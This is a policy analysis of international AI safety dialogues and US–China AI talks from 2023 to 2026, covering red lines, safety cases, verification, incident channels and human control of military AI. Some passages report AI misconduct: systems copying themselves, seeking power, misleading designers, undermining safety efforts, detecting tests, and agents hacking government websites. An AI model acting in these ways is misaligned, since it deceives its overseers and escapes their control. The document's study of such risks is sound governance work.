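| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models; shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
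| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five named red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, safety cases, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Red lines that other countries can verify; systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

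### Ditchley Park and Beijing: drawing the lines

Sources disagree about where the series began. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, says the first meeting was at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the Ditchley Foundation as a partner. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably through confusion with the government summit held there. The scientists released their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before that summit opened.

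The 19 signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to require outside audits and the registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also proposed red lines, without naming any, and said operators should have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. It is hard to see how operators could shut down every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. The signatories also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

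The Beijing meeting supplied the red lines. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group, and 13 of the 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions or companies or had served the Chinese state, compared with four of the 19 at Ditchley Park. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped with it;
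- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

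The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because tests prove little if the system can fool the testers. The lines also differ in how easily they could be enforced. A developer can test before release whether a model can copy itself, but power-seeking is a behavior that may appear only once the model is in use.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether its rules met a common standard. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which does not name them. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* describes the officials'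 attendance as a sign of tacit government support.

### Venice: checking claims

In Venice the scientists worked on enforcement, because red lines are of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer or a country respects them. The 31 signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu AI.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on minimum preparations for an emergency, such as registering models, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans. It also proposed stricter duties for developers as their models became more capable. For example, if a regulator set an early-warning threshold at 40 per cent on a test of laboratory skills, a model that scored 25 per cent would need only limited testing. The developer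 of a model that scored 45 per cent would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe, and independent auditors would check it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write such cases, but they usually understand their machines better than AI developers understand their models.

The third proposal was research on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what a developer, or eventually another state, says about its AI. Auditors might inspect a company, software might keep logs that can't be altered without detection, and chips might record how their owners use them. The signatories wanted methods that protect trade secrets, since governments are unlikely to let rivals read their companies' code. They asked for safety funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI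 research, instead of the third of research budgets requested earlier.

### Shanghai and London: dangers in the present

The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception by AI systems. The 32 signatories of its statement held that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' safety efforts, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record of the dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy whose head signed the statement, noted in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories again called for safety assurance from developers. They also asked for red lines with compliance that other countries could verify, an international body to coordinate the standards, and research on systems that are safe by design, because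 safeguards added afterwards are easier to remove.

At the Royal Society in London, the group shifted its focus from AI systems escaping human control to people misusing them. The signatories expected that "within the next year" non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and they thought some damage was now likely. The forecast is unusually specific for a joint statement, and its one-year period ends in April 2027.

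The proposed remedies are also more practical than before. The English text, published by the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua, includes cyber-capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release. The signatories wanted these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would give vetted defenders early access to a model so that they could fix software before attackers got the same model. To guard against biological attacks, the signatories asked governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and similar molecules to screen their orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

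According to the signatories, frontier systems could by then exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which puts them at or near the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, but the London statement does not use the term "red line". The new subject may also have been easier to agree on, because the United States and China compete to build the best models but neither wants criminals to shut down its hospitals.

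### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries can also agree on what to study. In April 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore to set common priorities for technical AI safety research, as The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) reported. They published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) on 8 May.

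The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities groups research by the stage of an AI system's life at which it would help. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a system can do and what harm might follow. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. Together they provide defence in depth, in which each layer catches some of the failures that earlier layers missed. If three independent layers each stopped 90 per cent of failures, one in a thousand would get through, but real layers are seldom independent, since a model that deceives its testers may also deceive its monitors.

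*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes the fullest case for sharing AI safety research. Companies and countries compete over what AI can do, but all of them lose if someone uses a model to start a pandemic. A better test for that danger helps a rival avoid a disaster without making its product faster or cheaper, so the inventor gives up little by publishing it. The paper makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

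That exception may be larger than it looks. Casper and Mindermann also report that doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. A company that discovers how to make agents reliable has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Research on finding software flaws is awkward to share because it helps attackers as well as defenders. Work on measurement is the easiest to share, and the government safety institutes have cooperated on it.

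The second exchange, on 18–19 May 2026, led to a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing for failures and misuse that are not prevented, including incident response and faster repair of vulnerable software. They added it because misuse had grown sharply and the best models with published weights were only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also gave more weight to models that detect they are being tested, and to developers' growing use of AI to supervise other AI.

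A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. "Least privilege", for example, means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and "interruptibility" means people can stop it. These principles concern what companies should do now, whereas the 2025 experts discussed what scientists should study. Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

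The Singapore exchange is also closer to governments than IDAIS is. A Singaporean state agency supplied most of its secretariat, and the 2026 contributors included staff of an Indian ministry, the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. All took part in a personal capacity, and this unofficial participation by government staff makes the exchange track 1.5 rather than track two.

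### A public campaign for red lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its organisers wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, according to the campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The call was a public campaign with no closed sessions, and its value lay in the signatories it could attract and the attention they drew.

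About 200 people signed at first. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. According to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, Hinton signed, as did Anthropic's head of information security and a co-founder of OpenAI. AI Safety Connect held a panel on red lines in New York that month, according to Communications of the ACM.

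Commentators noticed that the campaigners had not said where the lines should be. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, they gave examples, such as bans on mass surveillance, AI that impersonates people and the design of biological weapons, but committed to none. An article on CCStartup suggested that this vagueness might be necessary to hold a very loose coalition together. In an online discussion, a critic complained that the examples left out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone replied that a ban on self-improving systems would cover its precursors.

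The 24 signatories in Beijing had agreed on five specific lines, while the 300 behind the campaign asked governments to choose the lines. As far as is publicly known, governments had not chosen any by early December 2026, and a few weeks is too short to negotiate them.

### Traces in official documents

The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin, who claimed after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. Zhang helped found the series and did not name a policy document, so his claim needs checking against the tests that historians of Pugwash suggest for whether ideas passed from meetings into policy.

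In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. These match all the Beijing red lines except power-seeking. The wording and timing support a link to the scientists' dialogues, as does the fact that two researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the dialogues may have taken the idea of early warnings from the laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed "yellow lines" in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The laboratory could also have drawn on Western companies' safety frameworks. Developers do not have to follow the framework.

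**Chinese companies' commitments.** On 26 July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, led the release of revised safety commitments for companies. The revision added commitments to prevent frontier risks and cooperate internationally, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. Two of the academy's staff had signed the Shanghai statement days earlier, which supports a link between the scientists' dialogues and the commitments. However, the academy must have drafted the commitments before the Shanghai dialogue ended, so the timing does not support a link to that statement. The wording does not support a link either, because the companies did not define frontier risks or promise to respect any red line.

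China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference in Shanghai. The plan includes emergency response and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The scientists in Venice had asked for both contingency plans and mutual recognition ten months earlier, so the timing is consistent with their having influenced the plan. But mutual recognition is a standard idea in trade policy, and no public record shows who proposed it for the plan.

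In July 2026 Chinese president Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists at Stanford, describes this as his first known public mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. Three IDAIS signatories (Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi) are among the leaders of China's AI safety body, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), so the participants had a route to officials. But the idea did not start with IDAIS. MIRI also quotes China's UN ambassador saying in July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, that people must be able to "press the stop button". DigiChina's contributors also doubt that Xi means what safety researchers mean by loss of control, since the party's theory journal had just used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power.

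The ministers' statement from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul is the best Western candidate for a government text influenced by the scientists' dialogues. In it, ministers recognised a severe risk from models that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists' statement from Beijing, issued ten weeks earlier, had used almost the same phrase, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The timing and wording support a link, but METR had been testing models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and the ministers' text is closer to that term than to the scientists' "copy or improve". There is no public evidence that anyone who drafted the Seoul text attended the Beijing dialogue, and China did not endorse the Seoul text.

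Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the red lines statement in Beijing, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the companies' pledge in Seoul. The dialogue may have made the pledge easier for him to sign, but Zhipu then missed the pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework.

In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked for common approaches to testing AI and insisted that humans "must keep control over every life-and-death decision" (UN News, 2026). Zeng Yi had served on the UN's advisory body on AI and Bengio co-chairs its scientific panel, which supports a link between the scientists' dialogues and the Secretary-General's position. But the quoted wording seems to come from the much older debate about autonomous weapons.

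### Objections and replies

Scientists at these dialogues agree on far more than their governments do, but they are not a random sample of opinion in their countries, because people who think extreme AI risk is fanciful have little reason to attend. A 2026 UN consultation suggests how wide the gap with governments is. Governments were the only group to rank help with AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

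The signatories in Venice answered the claim that cooperation is impossible by arguing that states should treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. They pointed out that verification methods had allowed hostile states to reach agreements before. This is a fair reply, but an agreement among scientists does not show what their governments will accept. Chinese officials could welcome the red lines without giving anything up, whereas accepting an international audit of Chinese rules, which the same signatories wanted, would have been a serious concession.

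Agreed wording can also hide disagreement. The Beijing red line on weapons depends on the word "substantially". If a model raised a novice's chance of making a toxin from 1 to 3 per cent, one signatory might call that substantial because the chance had tripled, while another might disagree because it had risen by only two percentage points. Bengio's International AI Safety Report has footnotes for dissent, but the IDAIS texts have none, so someone who disagrees can only leave their name off. Zhou Bowen took part in the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but the organisers do not list him as a signatory. That may reflect his official position as much as his opinion.

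The Venice signatories admitted that scientists still had to build more consensus on risks and red lines, and the Beijing signatories described their list as incomplete. London's proposals are a better reply because they are more concrete. For example, it is clear whether a government requires DNA companies to screen orders.

The statements come from a small group of signatories. According to the organisers' lists, 58 people signed at least one of the first four, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed an earlier one. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee for 2026 had also signed an IDAIS statement. Similar conclusions from the dialogues, the Singapore experts and the red lines campaign are therefore only partly independent, because their participants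 overlap. None of the institutions on the first four IDAIS lists is in Africa, Latin America or India. The lists also do not include Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the field's Turing Award winners.

The campaign's organisers presented its list as a move beyond AI scientists to economists, diplomats and human rights advocates, and the Singapore exchange has brought in an Indian official and a few African and Asian groups. A small group that meets every year can also speak more frankly and build on its last text. But the dialogues could add a few scientists who doubt the danger and print their objections beside the statement, so that officials could see which points held up against criticism.

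## US–China talks, unofficial and official

Scientists at the dialogues could agree on red lines partly because none of them spoke for a government. Only officials can commit the United States and China to limits on AI, and they have rarely met to discuss the subject. They held their first formal meeting in May 2024 and did not hold another for more than two years. Unofficial talks between the two countries are older and more regular. Some cover military uses of AI, which the scientists largely left out of their statements.

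### The unofficial channels

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two of the American participants describe it in *From Geneva*, a recorded conversation (Hass and Edelman 2026). Both are former officials, and Ryan Hass helped run Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to Washington. Their Chinese counterparts include Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director. The participants discuss how AI could lead the two countries into a war neither wants, and how terrorists or criminals might use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

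Most of this work stays private, but in December 2020 the dialogue's leaders at the time, retired American general John Allen and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published paired essays in the magazine *Noema* on restricting AI-enabled weapons, including which targets should be off limits.

David Edelman argues that officials need unofficial talks because they have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of each problem. Participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and either government can disown the result. He concedes that unofficial talks never have better access than official ones, so they must offer better ideas. Hass adds that progress is "jagged", with several fruitless meetings followed by a sudden advance. That may well be true, but it also makes the dialogue hard to criticize for a lack of results, because an advance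 could always come at the next meeting.

AI companies have joined some unofficial talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, while large Chinese developers such as Baidu and Tencent stayed away. The two sides discussed AI's risks and investment in safety research. The public learned of the talks from the newspaper's report and had no agreed text to compare with later policy.

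The Asia Society, an American non-profit, has taken part in a track 1.5 dialogue. Serving officials attend such talks, so ideas reach a ministry more directly than they do from Brookings. Governments also find it harder to disown a proposal that their own staff helped to shape.

Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the subject at GovAI. The count is a poor measure of their influence, since the same specialists can attend several of them.

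### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side protested against American technology restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement.

Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and goals, and he wants officials to settle both before they meet. He had left government long before, so this is an outsider's view, but the two governments' accounts of the meeting support it.

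Better preparation might not have been enough. The Chinese government wanted to discuss the restrictions on technology, which the American government regarded as a matter of national security and would not negotiate. Diplomats could have discovered this disagreement in advance and agreed to leave the subject out, but the Chinese government would then have had to drop its main complaint in order to hold the talks.

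### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva dialogue, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement.

The statement covers only the final decision. If an AI system reports, based on satellite data, that missiles will land in fifteen minutes, the president alone decides whether to retaliate, so a human is in control. But that decision depends on an assessment nobody has time to check. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and on detailed ways to assess and control the risks.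 He would also extend the agreement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

How much did unofficial talks contribute? The four questions that historians' disputes over Pugwash suggest can be put to this case as well.

The idea of requiring human control over the use of nuclear weapons does not seem to have started in US–China track-two talks. In 2021 a commission advising the American government on AI and national security recommended that it affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The government's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop", and the United States, Britain and France made a joint pledge that year. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva meeting, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had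 begun to discuss AI and military risk in 2019, so it may have raised the idea earlier. But the American government had its own reasons for the policy, and the group could at most have made Chinese experts more comfortable with it.

The strongest part of the case is that the participants could plausibly reach senior policymakers in both capitals. Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister, and the American side included a retired general and former White House officials, although the Americans had left government before Biden took office.

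Official accounts suggest that the Lima nuclear agreement came from government talks instead. The White House presented it as building on the two governments' AI dialogue, and Kimmel recalls that they discussed nuclear command and control in a working group in 2024. Hass and Edelman spent much of their conversation defending the value of track-two talks but did not mention the agreement. If they thought their dialogue had led to it, they had an obvious opportunity to say so, though they may have stayed silent out of discretion.

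The two leaders might well have agreed without any unofficial talks. The American government was openly asking for the commitment, and Xi gave up little by making it, since he has no obvious wish to let a machine decide whether China goes to war. The case for track-two influence is therefore weaker here than for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, where scientists had at least a documented role in bringing the argument to Moscow.

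### Official talks resume

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry described a "constructive exchange" on AI and that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the plan the following Tuesday. The ministry announced no agenda.

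Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. He said they could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led the first session in New York in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI").

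Both men are their countries' lead trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the format was settled, contrasts trade-led talks with the 2024 approach, which treated AI as a matter for diplomats and science officials. The trade teams meet often and know each other, so the analysis predicted that they would provide a stable channel and that the talks would lean towards export controls and the governance of models.

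Kimmel argues that export controls belong in economic talks, so that disputes over them do not disrupt safety talks. That separation is difficult to maintain when the same two officials are in charge of both subjects. A dispute over chips or rare earths could now interrupt the talks about AI accidents, or one government could withhold cooperation on safety to win a concession on tariffs. But a safety agreement needs the support of officials who have their leaders' attention, and the scientists and junior diplomats who usually handle AI safety may not have it.

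### Comparing the two governments' accounts

Trump received Xi in Washington later in September, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Each government gave its own account of the results.

| Meeting in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | A "constructive exchange" and an intergovernmental dialogue | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
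| Washington, September | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; a communication channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits; a communication channel for "SI" incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Closer coordination on AI safety risks; AI should always remain under human control | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" to come |

The accounts match best for September, when both governments put the outcomes in writing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to a White House fact sheet, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows by comparing the two governments' wording. Foreign minister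 Wang Yi emphasized jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The difference in names matters because the two governments will need shared definitions if they want to do more than exchange views. Kimmel warns that Chinese officials may use words such as "secure" and "controllable" to mean protection against foreign technology, while Americans take them to mean that models are safe. He thinks an agreement is worth little if the parties define its terms differently.

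### An incident channel without a definition of incident

The channel is the most concrete result of the September summit. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian had recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents, among other practical steps. She warned that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Her proposal came first and she had contacts in both countries, so unofficial talks could have contributed to the agreement. But superpowers have used hotlines since the 1960s, so American officials did not need a Chinese scholar to suggest one.

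OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington could assure Beijing, after a similar accident, that no deliberate attack was under way. He thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

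A reassuring message is also hard to believe, since a government that had ordered an attack would deny it in the same words. The American side would have to add something the Chinese side could check, such as the addresses the agents were using, records of their instructions or a method for stopping them. To do that within hours, it would need the company to report the accident. Neither government has announced rules for sharing such data, and a company might fear that sharing it would expose how its systems work.

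A crisis line only works if the other side answers. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Treasury and trade officials speak more often, so a channel between them might work better, but they would have to find someone who understood the technical problem and could stop a military response.

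### Shenzhen and the military understanding

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. He said that the two governments would use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Testing practices are a promising subject because the safety institutes have already found that countries can share methods without sharing models.

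After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions.

A rule covering any military decision is different from a rule covering major operations. Some ships carry guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The first rule would seem to forbid these guns, while the second would not affect them. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in attacking them without necessarily controlling the attack.

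The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention military decisions. That omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's version, because the Chinese government's account also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) in Hong Kong's The Standard. But it would be difficult to hold the Chinese government to a commitment it has not published. The American government had not published its own account either when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting. Late in November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans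 in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but did not say when or what they would contain, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The announcement suggests a change of attitude, at least for the moment.

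When Russian president Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way summit in Shenzhen, the leaders missed an opportunity to extend the human-control commitment to a third nuclear power, as Sun had proposed in May. In their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI or human control.

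### The next meetings

The governments had set the next AI session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade teams, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue opens") from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. A published definition of an incident, or named contacts for the channel, would suggest that the session had dealt with the practical problems.

Trump and Xi also plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026, "Trump says Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cited sources who said the American hosts had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit chiefly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

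AI will have to compete with trade disputes for time in Miami. The tariff truce and cuts in import duties are still unsettled, according to AsiaOne. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

### The ChinaTalk survey

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk but have not settled what to discuss. In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published Kimmel's survey of 13 people who had tried to make such talks work. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in track-two talks or on AI safety.

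Kimmel asked both groups to rate 12 possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue on two scales from 1 to 5. "Feasibility" meant the chance that governments could make meaningful progress on a topic, given all the ways US–China talks fail. "Value" meant its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. He took some topics from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from press coverage of the planned talks.

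Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could succeed. The former officials gave better than even odds to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

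- the risk that current or near-future models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Kimmel explains the first three by noting that experts can discuss them in technical terms and that the two governments' interests mostly coincide. The scientists at the London dialogue in April had also discussed biological and cyber threats from non-state actors. Closing software flaws is not among the top four, although the former officials thought it feasible, so the respondents presumably considered it less valuable. It would also require close cooperation, Kimmel notes, because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws.

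Kimmel surveyed only 13 people, whom he found through his own contacts and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, enough to change the order of closely ranked topics. All seven had worked for the American government, so the survey doesn't show what Chinese officials would find feasible. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking of topics, because it appeared on nearly every topic.

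The former officials have seen promising talks collapse for unrelated reasons. China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions. By contrast, people who attend track-two talks may be too hopeful, because they meet the Chinese experts most interested in cooperation.

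However, the former officials' experience comes mostly from subjects on which one side stood to lose by agreeing. Their pessimism probably applies less to preventing terrorists from building biological weapons, which would benefit neither government, than to limiting frontier models, where each government fears giving the other an advantage. Kimmel similarly thinks the Chinese government may see proposals for a joint pause in AI training by 2029 as a covert way to contain China. He notes that it is trying to reach nuclear parity with the United States before it negotiates limits on nuclear weapons.

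He recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects, a much narrower scope than the September agreement on "risks and benefits". The group would exchange information with little effort before attempting more. He also wants both governments to seek advice from companies, scientists and think tanks, for example through a public call for comments like the one the American government issued on trade in 2026.

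### Two governments or all of them

Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. They have a good case, since almost all frontier developers are in one of the two countries. The US and Chinese governments have endorsed the same summit declaration only twice, and neither text contained specific limits. The Paris summit statement, in line with the earlier summits, covered only civil uses of AI, so an agreement on nuclear weapons or military decisions would have to come from outside the summits.

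National governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and Edelman expects international organisations to find it harder still. He therefore expects US–China talks to remain at the forefront of global discussions.

Critics doubt that either government wants more than the appearance of progress. Kimmel accepts that both could use talks to look responsible, or to delay binding rules, while changing nothing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told The Standard that Xi's goal was to keep talking. He was describing the US–China relationship as a whole, but the AI record of 2026 fits fairly well, with three summits and no published rule. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan expects no arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future. He suggests that Trump is willing to hold discussions because Trump believes the United States is ahead, in which case a Chinese breakthrough might make him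 less willing.

Bilateral talks also depend heavily on the two countries' leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in power, NDTV reported. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor would not have the same friendship with Xi. Declarations from the global AI summits have survived changes of government, but largely because they require so little.

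Other countries have reason to worry about being left out. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the British think tank RUSI summed up the Shenzhen summit with Putin as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". He was talking about international courts and norms, but delegates from poorer countries make a similar complaint about AI. At a UN conference in Geneva, Edelman met people who felt that their countries were given AI rules they had no part in writing. Some wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

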